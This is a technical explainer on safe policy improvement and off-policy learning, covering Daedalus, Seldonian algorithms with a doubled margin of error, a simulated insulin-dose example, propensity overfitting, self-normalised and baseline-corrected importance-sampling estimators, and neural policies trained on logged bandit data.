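Thomas and colleagues tested the batch algorithm on mountain car, with the existing policy's estimated value as the required level and an error rate of 5%. They compared three lower bounds: the strict one that cuts off the upper tail, the t bound, and a bootstrap bound. To compute the bootstrap bound, the algorithm resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times with replacement, averages each resample, and takes a value from the low end of the averages, after correcting for bias and skew.

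Without cross-validation, they ran 100 trials at each of four data sizes: 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. The strictest bound never changed the policy at 50 trajectories and first gave an improvement at 900. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy. With cross-validation, 400 trajectories were enough instead of 900, though the paper mentions this result without showing the data.

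The saving is useful, but its size is uncertain. The experiment tested no dataset sizes between 200 and 900, so the version without cross-validation might have succeeded at 500 or even 400. The comparison also measures only the returns of the final policies, not how often the safety test rejected a candidate. Fewer overfitted candidates would explain the gain, but the experiment does not show this directly.

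In the thesis, Thomas repeated the batch tests with other versions of importance sampling, and the results show more clearly when cross-validation helps. One test used a gridworld, a four-by-four board on which the algorithm must move from one corner to the opposite one within ten steps, losing a point at each step. The existing policy earned 0.22 on returns scaled from 0 to 1. With 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap version with cross-validation changed the policy, but with 700, every version improved it. Cross-validation still greatly helped the version with the strict bound at 700 trajectories, but it slightly lowered the return of the bootstrap version. According to Thomas, overfitting was no longer a problem there, and cross-validation sometimes chose too small an α.

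Mountain car and the advertising simulator showed the same pattern. The advertising evidence is limited. The computations were slow, so Thomas averaged over only ten trials and did not run cross-validation on more than 30,000 trajectories. The thesis leaves open whether another form of regularisation would work better.

### Daedalus and the reuse of safety data

The batch algorithm improves a policy at most once. Thomas and colleagues also built an incremental version, Daedalus, which they named after the mythical inventor who urged Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of approved policies, at first only the existing one, and repeats four steps:

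1. Use the approved policy with the highest estimated value to collect a fixed number of new trajectories.
2. Add a fifth of them to the candidate data and the rest to the safety data.
3. Run the batch algorithm.
4. If it returns a policy with a higher estimated value than every approved one, add that policy to the list and empty the safety data.

Collecting new data with better policies helps later searches. The batch algorithm had to evaluate good policies using trajectories from a poor one. With 200 trajectories in mountain car, its t and bootstrap versions reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Incremental versions with the same two bounds reached 0.7 to 0.86, without cross-validation in either case.

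Discarding the safety data widens the margin, so Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2, a variant that keeps the data. In mountain car, each round added 50 trajectories, 40 of them to the safety data, so Daedalus2 has 360 safety trajectories after nine rounds. If Daedalus approved a policy in the eighth round and emptied its safety data, it has only 40 after the ninth, and with the same spread its margin is three times as wide.

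However, old safety data can influence later candidates. Suppose the first safety set happens to contain unusually many successful users who saw offer A. Their data help a policy that favours A pass the safety test. The site adopts that policy and so collects more data about A, and the next search produces another policy that favours A. Daedalus2 then tests this candidate partly on the same users. Because the candidate depends on some of its test data, the weighted returns may be biased.

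Thomas and colleagues accepted this because they expected the effect to be small. In the thesis, Thomas argues that a safety test reveals only whether a candidate passed, and that this result affects the next candidate indirectly, through the policy that collects the next data. Daedalus2 also uses the safety data to estimate which approved policy is best, which gives the data another way to influence later candidates, but Thomas and colleagues consider this influence minor too. They weigh these risks against the benefit of a growing safety set and the caution of the strict bound, whose actual error rate is usually far below the permitted rate. The first policy change is unaffected because the existing policy has collected all the data up to that point, so with the strict bound that change keeps its full guarantee.

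Daedalus2 was tested on the gridworld, mountain car and the advertising simulator, using each of the three bounds with and without cross-validation. The bootstrap versions did best and could guarantee an improvement with as few as 50 trajectories, ten of which were used for the search. The strict bound needed the most data. Every version approved bad policies less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car and never in the other two problems, against an allowed rate of 5%.

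These error rates are reassuring about the algorithm as a whole but are weaker evidence about the reuse of safety data. The required level stayed at the original policy's value throughout. By the time reuse could bias a test, the algorithm had usually found a much better policy, and many later candidates would have cleared the old level easily. A harder test would raise the required level after each improvement. The advertising result also comes from only ten trials. If each trial had a 25% chance of a wrong approval, ten trials would still produce none about 6% of the time.

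In these runs, cross-validation raised returns early, when there was little candidate data. Thomas and colleagues switched it off after the first approved change because keeping it on took much longer and brought little further improvement. In the thesis's incremental runs, however, cross-validation often lowered the return once data were plentiful, particularly with the bootstrap bound.

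## Doubling the predicted margin of error in Seldonian algorithms

Mixing with the existing policy keeps the search away from extreme policies that look good by chance, but it also rules out some good policies. Later versions of the 2015 algorithm drop this limit and instead double the predicted margin of error, which makes the search's forecast of the safety test more pessimistic.

These versions belong to a wider class called Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed for machine learning in general in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The name refers to Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

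### Behavioural constraints

The 2015 algorithm lets a company set a minimum for one quantity, the policy's value. A Seldonian algorithm lets its user state any number of behavioural constraints. Each constraint has a function g, which is positive if a solution behaves unacceptably and zero or negative otherwise, and a permitted failure probability δ. A solution can be a policy or a rule for making predictions. If D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the solution it returns, the algorithm must satisfy, for every constraint i,

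Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

The designer looks for an algorithm that meets this condition and does well on a main objective, such as value or accuracy. The 2015 guarantee is the special case with one constraint, g(π) = ρ − V(π), where V(π) is the policy's value and ρ is the required level. Because g must be low, the safety test now computes an upper bound on g and returns the candidate if that bound is at most zero.

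The probability in the formula comes from randomness in the data. A particular solution either violates a constraint or does not, but the algorithm returns different solutions from different data sets. Thomas and colleagues rejected a weaker rule that would let the algorithm return any solution the data support with confidence 1 − δ, because testing many solutions on the same data increases the chance of an error.

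"No Solution Found" always counts as acceptable. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on an approximation, such as the normality assumption behind Student's t. The approximation can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In their simulated hiring problem, a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume normality, needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the t version needed about 10,000.

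The guarantee does not cover harms that the user never thought to constrain. It also applies only to what the algorithm itself returns. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out, a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate an existing solution trained by another algorithm.

### From maximum performance to a doubled margin

UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains how the search for a candidate solution developed. The simplest search picks the solution with the best estimated performance on the candidate data, but that solution often violates a constraint and fails the safety test, so the algorithm returns no solution.

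The next version considers only solutions that it predicts will pass, using the 2015 forecast restated for g. If ḡ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates of g in the candidate data, and m is again the size of the safety set, a solution qualifies if

ḡ + t × s/√m ≤ 0

According to UMass, this can work well when the objective and the constraints are aligned. When they conflict, the search tends to be over-confident that its candidate will pass, probably because it overfits the candidate data. The remedy, which UMass calls "a hack", is to double the second term:

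ḡ + 2 × t × s/√m ≤ 0

The safety test itself keeps the single margin.

UMass' tutorial *Coding Environment Setup* shows why it matters when the objective conflicts with a constraint. In its worked example, the algorithm fits a line to 5,000 simulated points and tries to minimize the mean squared error, but one constraint requires the error to stay above 1.25. The best possible line has an error of 1, so the search lowers the error until it reaches the constraint, and the resulting candidate is one that it predicts will only just pass.

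With the single margin, about 0.043 here, the search would stop at an error of about 1.293 on the candidate data, and the safety test would require about the same error on the safety data. Even without overfitting, the candidate would pass only about half the time. With the doubled margin, the search stops at about 1.336. The line UMass gives as the program's output has a true error of about 1.34, roughly one margin more than the test requires.

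Over-confidence can also occur when the objective and the constraint do not conflict. In the 2015 algorithm, both concerned the policy's value, but with few trajectories the search still chose candidates that failed.

### The copied sequence with a doubled margin

The policy that copied one lucky user had a predicted bound of 51.2 − 42.6 = 8.6, far above the required 0.5. Doubling the margin gives

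51.2 − 2 × 42.6 = −34.0

The search now predicts that this policy will fail. The behaviour policy now ranks far above the copied sequence, although its predicted bound also drops, from 0.40 to 0.31.

The correction works well here partly because of the 20/80 split. The split had halved the margin, which made the prediction positive, and doubling the margin cancels this. The result is close to the ordinary t bound from the 20 candidate trajectories alone, which was −37.3.

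Even with the doubled margin, a policy that copies three lucky users passes the predicted safety test, as it would with the ordinary bound. Its predicted bound is about +14, compared with about −15 for a policy that copies two. With 40 candidate and 60 safety trajectories, a policy would have to copy seven lucky users to pass. A flexible enough policy could do this, because about half of the 40 candidate users have a return of 1.

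### Why two?

The factor of two has no derivation. UMass' *Advanced Topics* lists as an open problem whether a more principled way of predicting the test's result could replace it. Thomas and colleagues also leave open whether doubling is enough to make the algorithm succeed eventually. If some solution satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the chance of "No Solution Found" should fall to zero as the data grow, but they had not proved this. *Advanced Topics* mentions such a proof for a different Seldonian algorithm, which was designed to make the proof possible.

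Suppose a policy is chosen without looking at the data, its predicted bound with the doubled margin exactly equals the required level, and nothing else is known about its value. With 20 candidate and 80 safety trajectories, the policy has about a 77% chance of passing the safety test under a normal approximation. Raising that chance to 95% would require multiplying the margin by about 3.2 instead of 2.

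Searching over policies makes matters worse because it tends to select those whose estimates are too high by chance. With the 20/80 split, doubling adds a margin of about 0.83 standard errors of the candidate mean, which is roughly the average overestimate for the best of three equally good policies with independent errors. For the best of 1,000, the average is 3.2 standard errors, so doubling guarantees nothing about the next candidate.

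A larger factor would also lead the search to reject more policies that would usually pass the safety test. With a required level of 0.5, the earlier policy worth 0.6 has an 80% chance of passing with about 620 safety trajectories, but a search with the doubled margin typically predicts a pass only from about 1,080. Between those sizes, the search may reject this policy and choose a more cautious one.

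### How much data to hold back

The right factor depends on how the algorithm divides the data between the search and the test, which varies among published versions. The 2019 regression algorithms kept the 2015 split of 20% for the search and 80% for the test. The UMass tutorial uses 40/60 and leaves the best split as an open question. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H*, which applies the software library to logged trajectories from a small gridworld, also uses 400 of its 1,000 trajectories for the search and the rest for the test. The toolkit's diabetes example uses half for each.

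The table repeats the calculation above for 100 trajectories. The last column shows how many equally good policies, with independent errors, it takes for the winner's average overestimate to equal the extra margin.

| Search / test | Margin in the test, if the standard deviation is 1 | Chance of passing at the predicted edge | Factor needed for a 95% chance | Policies covered by the extra margin |
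|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 0.19 | 77% | 3.2 | 3 |
| 40 / 60 | 0.22 | 85% | 2.6 | 7 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.24 | 88% | 2.4 | 13 |

Moving data from the test to the search makes the doubled margin more effective but widens the margin in the test. The best split depends on the problem. A company comparing a handful of similar policies has little risk of overestimating their performance and can keep more data for the test, while a search over a flexible policy class needs more data.

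UMass suggests treating the choice as a stopping problem, in which the search takes data from the safety set until it has enough. The test remains valid if the decision to stop depends only on data already taken, because the remaining safety data are untouched. After a failed run, UMass advises using entirely new data for the next safety test, so a company that has used up 80 trajectories must collect a fresh set before it tries again.

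### The margin in later versions

Thomas and colleagues used the doubled margin in their 2019 fairness experiments. They predicted whether students at a Brazilian university would have a grade average of at least 3.0, while limiting differences between men and women under five definitions of fairness. They ran 250 trials at each data size. The version based on Student's t-test violated its constraint in fewer than 5% of trials at every data size, but it often returned no solution when data were scarce. If doubling the margin helped, the algorithm would return a solution more often, but the paper does not compare single and doubled margins.

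Versions of the algorithm differ in whether they double the predicted margin. The 2019 pseudocode for the regression algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality has no factor of two, although the caption calls the prediction conservative. A 2019 adaptation to one-step decisions with fairness constraints, listed in *Conformal Policy Control*, doubles the margin with either bound. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes the library's search without specifying a factor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same sequence of split, search and test to language models.

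### Tuning an insulin calculator

Thomas and colleagues also tried the Seldonian approach on simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes. People with this condition inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. A dose calculator uses the formula

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

where CF and CR are settings that must suit the individual. A physician proposes a range for each, and the algorithm looks for a narrower range that works better for that patient.

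Each trajectory was one simulated day with three meals of random size at random times. The simulator drew that day's CR from the range 8.5 to 11 and its CF from the range 10 to 15. The return penalised deviations from the target, with twice the weight on low readings. The constraint was that the new range not make low blood sugar more prevalent, with δ = 0.05.

The policy here is a range of settings from which the simulator draws once a day, so importance weights cannot multiply over the day's meals. Each candidate range covered a quarter of the original area, so a day inside it would have a weight of 4 and a day outside it a weight of 0. Before an adjustment based on an approximate model of the patient, Thomas and colleagues' estimator reduces to a plain average over the days inside the range. With 60 days of records, about 15 would count towards any one range.

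The algorithm compared only 27 preset ranges. It tested all of them on all the data at a stricter error rate, which avoided the need to split the data. It therefore did not have to predict the test result or double the predicted margin of error. For large samples, the stricter rate widens each margin by about three quarters.

In 200 trials with one simulated patient, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned a new range after one month of data and always did after about 180 days. It never increased the prevalence of low blood sugar. A comparison algorithm that chose the range with the best estimated return often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, and needed about 75 days of data to reduce the rate of such mistakes to 5%. By then, the Seldonian algorithm was also returning solutions frequently, so the safety guarantee required little extra data.

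Conditions were favourable because 27 fixed ranges allow little overfitting and both the objective and the constraint penalised low blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues instead prohibited any increase in time spent with high blood sugar, all 27 ranges either broke the constraint or lowered the return, and the algorithm output "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials.

Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* repeats the problem with a search and a split, but uses a different simulator and patient. It generated up to 2,500 days of data and ran 100 trials at each of ten data sizes. The algorithm began to return solutions at about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days to return one in every trial. It never violated the constraint, whereas a version without the constraint or the safety test still violated it with up to 100 days of data. Because the simulator and patient differ, it is impossible to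 tell how much of the longer wait came from the split.

The earliest solutions are based on very little data. With 15 days of data, the safety half contains seven or eight days, and only two or three of them would typically fall inside a candidate range. A t bound is hard to trust with so few days, even though the trials produced no violations.

The developers could see directly that the first version of this example overfitted. They let the search choose a rectangle of any size within the physician's range, and it shrank the rectangle until it contained only a few days. An average over so few days can look excellent by chance. Penalising small rectangles did not fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the shape as a square with one third of the original area and let the search choose only its position.

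## How a learner can exploit importance weights in one-step logs

When the insulin search shrank its rectangle to a few good days, it in effect chose which records to count. A search can do the same when each trajectory is a single decision, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. It can therefore overfit even though the weights don't multiply over many steps. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, showed that a search can improve a policy's estimate just by making the logged actions more or less probable, whether or not they were good. They called this propensity overfitting, after the propensity, the probability the behaviour policy gave to the logged action.

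Each record in such a log contains an input (the visitor's features), an output (the advertisement) and a loss. The loss is the reward with its sign reversed, so a good policy has a low loss. The ordinary importance-sampling estimate is the average of weight times loss.

### Copying the log or avoiding it

Swaminathan and Joachims' example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs, and each input has one correct output. The loss is −2 for the correct output and −1 for any other. All inputs are equally likely, and the behaviour policy picks outputs uniformly at random, so every logged output has probability 1/k. The search may choose any deterministic policy. The best one always gives the correct output and has a true loss of −2.

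Suppose no input appears twice in the log. Then one of the available policies gives each logged input its logged output with probability 1, so every weight is 1 ÷ (1/k) = k. Every loss is −1 or lower, so the estimate is −k or lower. With k = 1,000 and 20 records, the estimate is −1,000 or lower, although no policy can have a true loss below −2. The policy has only copied random choices, and its true loss is close to −1.

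The best policy looks much worse on the same log. Swaminathan and Joachims write that its estimate concentrates around −2, but this requires many more records than inputs. With 20 records, there is a 98% chance that the log contains no right output. The best policy then disagrees with every record, so its weights and its estimate are all zero.

More data reduces this overfitting only slowly. If n records contain l distinct inputs, some policy still has an estimate of −k × l/n or lower. With 5,000 records, nearly all of the 1,000 inputs appear and this bound is about −199. With 500,000 records, a policy that gives each input its most frequently logged output still has an estimate of about −8. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a model that memorises its training data cannot go below the lowest possible loss.

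Shifting the losses does not solve the problem. If we add 2 to every loss, the right output has a loss of 0 and any other output has a loss of 1. The best policy then has a true loss and an estimated loss of 0. But any policy that chooses a different output from the logged one in every record also has an estimated loss of 0, because its weights are all zero. For the log of 20 records, 98% of all deterministic policies do this, and nearly all of those policies have a true loss close to 1.

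Both failures come from the average weight, S = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n. Adding a constant C to every loss raises every policy's true loss by C but raises its estimated loss by C × S. A search can therefore lower the estimate by giving the logged actions more probability when losses are negative, which raises S, or less probability when losses are positive, which lowers S. The 2015 safe-improvement algorithm used returns between 0 and 1, which correspond to negative losses, so its search could improve the estimate by favoring the logged actions. When bad outcomes are penalized, a treatment policy can lower its estimated loss by avoiding the treatments recorded for patients who did badly.

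*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) objects that Swaminathan and Joachims gave an example of propensity overfitting but no formal definition. They did propose a way to detect it.

### Checking the average weight

S equals 1 on average for any policy chosen without looking at the data, provided the behaviour policy gives every output some probability. In the example, S is 1,000 for the copying policy and 0 for the avoiding ones. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore treat a large departure from 1 as a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

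How large a departure matters depends on the data. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, trained an image classifier on 50,000 logged guesses. The standard error of S was below 0.013, so they advised discarding any solution with S outside the range 0.974 to 1.026. They also derived a limit on the chance that S differs from 1 by ε or more for a single fixed policy:

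2 × exp(−2nε²p²)

Here p is the lowest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action. With p = 0.1 and 50,000 records, the chance that S differs from its expected value by 0.1 or more is below 0.01%. With 500 records, the formula gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative. Joachims and colleagues note that a rich policy class is still likely to contain some policy whose S is far from its expected value, and a search on the ordinary estimate can choose that policy.

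The check is of little use when trajectories are long and records are few. In the earlier example with 20 candidate users and ten visits each, S is either 0 or at least 51.2 for every deterministic policy, so the check would reject all of these policies, including the good ones.

A policy can also pass the check with a poor estimate. If one record has weight n and the others have weight zero, S is exactly 1, but the estimate depends on a single record. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) instead recommends rejecting an estimate if its effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is below 1% of n. But that rule would accept the copying policy in the example, because its weights are all equal, which makes its effective sample size n, so it makes sense to use both checks.

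Analysts can also use the average weight, S, to detect faulty records. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) proposed this test for display-advertising logs, since S should be near 1 for any new policy if the site recorded its probabilities correctly. The test cannot detect a hidden factor that influenced both the site's choices and the users' responses. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that if analysts estimate the probabilities from the log without accounting for such a factor, S still averages 1 but the value estimates are biased.

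### What dividing by the weights repairs

Swaminathan and Joachims address this problem with the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. The estimate then stays within the range of the observed losses, and adding C to every loss raises it by exactly C. In the log of 20 records, the copying policy's estimate changes from about −1,000 to about −1, which is close to the true value. A policy that avoids the whole log no longer gets a perfect score when losses are positive, because its estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. With so few records, the best policy's estimate is usually undefined too, since the log rarely contains a correct output.

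But a policy can still get too good an estimate by matching only the records with the lowest losses. With 5,000 records, the example's log contains about five right outputs. A policy could copy those five and, for every other input, give an output that never appears with that input in the log. Its self-normalised estimate would be −2, the same as the best policy's, although its true loss is close to −1. Both policies match the log on the same records, so they have the same weights, the same S and the same effective sample size. Distinguishing between them requires new data or a narrower policy class.

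The policy that copied one lucky user's ten offers had the same flaw. Its self-normalised estimate was 1, but its true value was 0.5. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) gives a case where the estimate is 1 even though the best possible value is 0.

A learner can sometimes exploit the division by the sum of the importance weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) considers continuous actions that the behaviour policy drew from a limited range. A new policy can move part of its probability outside that range, where the log has no records. This reduces the sum of the weights and raises the estimated value, without any evidence that the new actions are good.

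### Counterfactual risk minimisation

A companion paper takes a different approach, which is to choose the policy with the best guarantee instead of the best estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, scale the losses to lie between −1 and 0 and clip the weights, replacing any weight above a limit M by M. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ, every policy in the class satisfies

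true loss ≤ L + √(18 × V × Q / n) + 15 × M × Q / (n − 1)

where L is the clipped estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted losses, and Q = log(10N/γ). N measures the capacity of the policy class, roughly the number of policies that a sample of 2n records can tell apart.

Unlike the t bound, this bound holds for all policies at once, so it remains valid after a search, but its margin is wide. With N = 1,000, γ = 0.05, M = 10 and V = 1, the bound lies 0.33 above the estimate for 10,000 records and 2.3 above it for 1,000 records. The scaled losses span a range of only 1, so the bound for 1,000 records is uninformative.

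Swaminathan and Joachims therefore use the form of the bound but not its constants. The capacity term is the same for every policy, so only the estimate and its variance affect the choice. The search minimises

L + λ × √(V/n)

The square root is the standard error of the estimate, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The 2015 safe-improvement algorithm predicted its bound similarly, but here λ comes from validation on held-out records. The penalty discourages policies far from the behaviour policy, because their weights usually vary more.

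*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that extending a single-policy bound to a whole class of policies typically adds complexity terms that make the bound impractical to optimise. Some methods from 2024 avoid this by modifying the importance weights so that the penalty is the same for every policy, which lets the learner ignore the penalty and maximise the modified estimate.

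The variance penalty can also fail. When losses are positive, a policy that gives every logged output zero probability has a weighted loss of zero on every record. Its estimate is 0, the best possible, and its sample variance is also 0, so it receives no penalty. For this reason, Swaminathan and Joachims warn that propensity overfitting also affects the variance estimate, especially with positive losses. The copying policy can also receive no penalty. If none of the 20 logged outputs is right, its weighted losses are all −1,000, so their variance is zero.

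Scaling the losses to between −1 and 0 helps because the worst loss becomes 0, so a policy that avoids the logged actions gets the worst possible estimate instead of the best. In the example, copying wrong outputs no longer lowers the estimate, since each now has a loss of 0. But real logs contain many records with losses between the best and the worst, and copying those still lowers the estimate.

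### The Norm-POEM experiments

Swaminathan and Joachims built two learning algorithms on this principle. POEM uses the ordinary estimate with the variance penalty. Norm-POEM replaces the estimate with the self-normalised one, L_SN, and estimates its variance as

Σ wᵢ² × (lossᵢ − L_SN)² / (Σ wᵢ)²

This variance is also zero when one lucky record has all the weight, because the estimate then equals that record's loss. Norm-POEM can therefore still miss the kind of overfitting in the copied-sequence example.

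Both algorithms were tested on four public datasets in which each item can have several labels. Scene has 6 possible labels, Yeast 14, TMC 22 and LYRL 4. The behaviour policy, a model trained on 5% of the labelled data, went through the training set four times and sampled a set of labels for each item each time. The learner saw how many labels were wrong but not which ones. The logs ranged from about 4,800 records for Scene to 93,000 for LYRL, and a quarter of each log was used to tune M and λ.

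The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs. The last row gives the result for a model trained on the correct labels, which is roughly the best a learner could achieve.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Self-normalised, no variance penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |
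| Norm-POEM | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

Norm-POEM beat POEM by a statistically significant margin on all four datasets. It closed 38% of the gap between POEM and the fully informed model on Yeast, but only 8% on TMC. On TMC the variance penalty mattered far more. Without it, the self-normalised search produced a policy worse than the behaviour policy.

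Swaminathan and Joachims then checked whether propensity overfitting explained the difference. With negative losses, POEM's chosen policies had an average weight between 1.23 and 5.35. With positive losses, the average was between 0.00 and 0.27, and the policies were much worse. On TMC, these policies got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, while random guessing would get 11 wrong. Norm-POEM's average weight stayed between 0.82 and 0.98, and its test results hardly changed with the sign of the losses.

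This is good evidence that the ordinary estimate caused the failure, since only a constant had changed. However, the average weight poorly predicts how much performance suffers. On TMC with negative losses, POEM's average weight was 2.8, but Norm-POEM improved on its result by less than 4%.

The running times fit the same explanation. Each Norm-POEM step takes more computation, but the whole search on TMC took 228 seconds, compared with 717 for POEM. Swaminathan and Joachims found that POEM was pushing the probability of every training record with a negative loss toward 1, which drove its parameters to large values.

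### From division to subtraction

The self-normalised estimate is awkward for large datasets because it is a ratio of two sums over the whole log. Neural-network training normally computes unbiased updates from small batches of records, which this ratio doesn't allow. Joachims and colleagues avoided this problem by showing that optimising the self-normalised estimate gives the same solution as optimising the ordinary estimate with the right constant subtracted from every loss. They try several constants and keep the solution with the best self-normalised estimate.

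In the image experiment, the loss was 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Training without subtracting a constant from the loss produced a classifier worse than the behaviour policy, which was wrong 49% of the time. Constants between 0.8 and 1.0 worked well, and the error fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew. Subtracting 1 puts the losses between −1 and 0, the scale that the companion paper recommends. This correction does not address a separate instability in large neural networks.

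Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, turned the subtraction into a general estimator. In terms of rewards r, it is

β + average of w × (r − β)

which equals the ordinary estimate plus β × (1 − S). For any constant β fixed in advance, it is unbiased. They proved that one choice of β gives the lowest mean squared error among estimators that use a single constant in this way:

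β* = covariance(w, wr) / variance(w)

A constant other than β* minimises the variance of the updates during training. The proof about mean squared error did not cover the self-normalised estimator, which is biased in finite samples. In simulated recommendation tasks, a search with β* learned faster than a self-normalised search but reached a similar value. For small-batch training, the constant that minimises update variance gave clearly better policies than Joachims and colleagues' method. On real logs from the online shop Zozotown, the average relative error in estimating a policy's value was 10.8% with β* and 11.1% with self-normalisation. With standard deviations of almost 4 percentage points, this difference is too small to favour either.

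Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, supplied the missing comparison. They assume independent records, bounded rewards and bounded weights that average 1. Under these conditions, the self-normalised estimator behaves in large samples like the additive one with β set to the policy's true value v. Since β* is the best constant, the additive estimator's mean squared error is no higher, apart from a remainder that shrinks as 1/n². If β* differs from v and the weights vary, the additive estimator is strictly better once n is large enough. The difference in variance is

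variance(w) × (v − β*)² / n

The additive estimator's advantage over the self-normalised one can be small. Suppose a site logged offers A and B equally often, users accept them 60% and 40% of the time, and a new policy shows A with probability 0.8. The variance is 0.486/n for the ordinary estimator, 0.330/n for the self-normalised one and 0.326/n for the additive one. Self-normalisation removes about a third of the variance, and the additive correction removes about 1% of what is left. For a deterministic policy and uniform logging, as in the example with k inputs, β* equals v and the advantage disappears.

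Analysts must estimate β* from the log. If they use the same records to estimate β* and the policy's value, the value estimate has a bias that shrinks as 1/n, like the bias of self-normalisation. Using separate parts of the log for the two estimates removes this bias. Jeunen and Gupta still call self-normalisation a stable and convenient default for very small samples.

Their theorem also concerns the evaluation of a fixed policy, and the best constant for evaluation can be a bad one for search. In the example with k inputs, the rewards are 2 for the right output and 1 for any other. With β = 2, the estimate for the best policy is always exactly 2, so no other constant could be more accurate. But every policy that avoids the logged outputs has S = 0 and also gets an estimate of 2. With β = 1, these policies get an estimate of 1, which is about right, and copying wrong outputs from the log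 doesn't raise a policy's estimate.

Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, question whether better estimators lead to better policies. With many actions, a search that maximises an importance-weighted estimate can stall for long periods or stop at one of very many poor local optima. In their comparison of methods on datasets with 60,000 to a million actions, how easy an objective was to optimise predicted the quality of the learned policy better than how accurately it estimated value. A simpler objective, which raises the probability of logged actions in proportion to a weight based on their reward, often produced better policies. This objective does not estimate a policy's value, so a site would still need a separate estimate before deciding whether to adopt the learned policy.

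## Large neural networks trained on logged choices

Large neural networks can often memorise every record in their training data, even when the labels are random. Even so, those trained on labelled data usually do well on new examples. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, David Brandfonbrener and three colleagues at New York University studied whether this is also true of networks trained on logged choices, where each record shows the reward of only one action. They found that it is true of networks trained to predict rewards, but not of networks trained directly as policies to maximise an importance-weighted estimate of reward.

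### Three sources of regret

The regret of a learned policy is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the learned one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues divide it into three parts:

regret = approximation error + estimation error + bandit error

The approximation error is what the site loses because the network cannot represent the best policy. The other two errors can be separated by considering the same network trained on the same visitors with every action's reward visible. The estimation error is how far that network's policy falls short of the best one it can represent, and it comes from noisy rewards and a limited number of visitors. The bandit error is the further loss from seeing only the chosen action's reward.

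Suppose the best possible policy is worth 0.60, the best representable one 0.58, the fully informed one 0.55 and the one learned from the log 0.40. The three errors are then 0.02, 0.03 and 0.15. The last of these, the bandit error, can be negative when the behaviour policy is nearly optimal and rewards are very noisy, because the logged choices may then indicate good actions more reliably than the rewards do.

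### Action-stability

A policy-based learner maximises the importance-weighted estimate. A reward-predicting learner, also called value-based or the direct method, fits a function f(x, a) to the logged rewards by least squares and then picks the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose showing a visitor offer A earns a reward of 1, showing offer B earns 2, and the behaviour policy picks between them with a fair coin flip. The network is large enough to treat each visitor separately. A visitor who was shown A adds 1 × π(A)/0.5 = 2π(A) to the total that training maximises, and a visitor who was shown B adds 2 × π(B)/0.5 = 4π(B). Each term is highest when the policy always shows that visitor the logged offer, so the learned policy copies the coin flips, even though B is better for every visitor. If the site flipped the coins again, the learned policy would change for about half the visitors.

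This is propensity overfitting again, and the optimism gap is large. Every weight is 2, so the policy's estimated value is about 3, although no policy has a true value above 2. This policy's true value for these visitors is about 1.5, the same as the behaviour policy's.

The reward predictor does not have this problem. It fits a record with A perfectly if f(x, A) = 1 and a record with B perfectly if f(x, B) = 2, so the pair of predictions (1, 2) fits in both cases. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable at a record if a single prediction is optimal whichever action the behaviour policy took. Even with a stable objective, the network still has to use similar visitors who saw the other offer to infer what that offer would have earned.

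Policy-based objectives multiply π(a|x) by a number computed from the reward and the logging probability. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that such an objective is action-stable only if this number is positive for exactly one action. Dividing by the logging probability changes the number's size but not its sign, so the instability is separate from the high variance of importance weights.

Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward can help. With a baseline of 1.5, offer A scores −0.5 and B scores 0.5, so the policy moves away from A and towards B. But if the offers are worth 3 and 4 for some other visitors, both scores stay positive and the policy still copies the log for those visitors. A baseline that works for everyone must lie between the best and second-best reward for each visitor, and finding one is generally as hard as predicting the rewards. The single constant that Joachims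 and colleagues subtract in place of self-normalisation has the same limitation.

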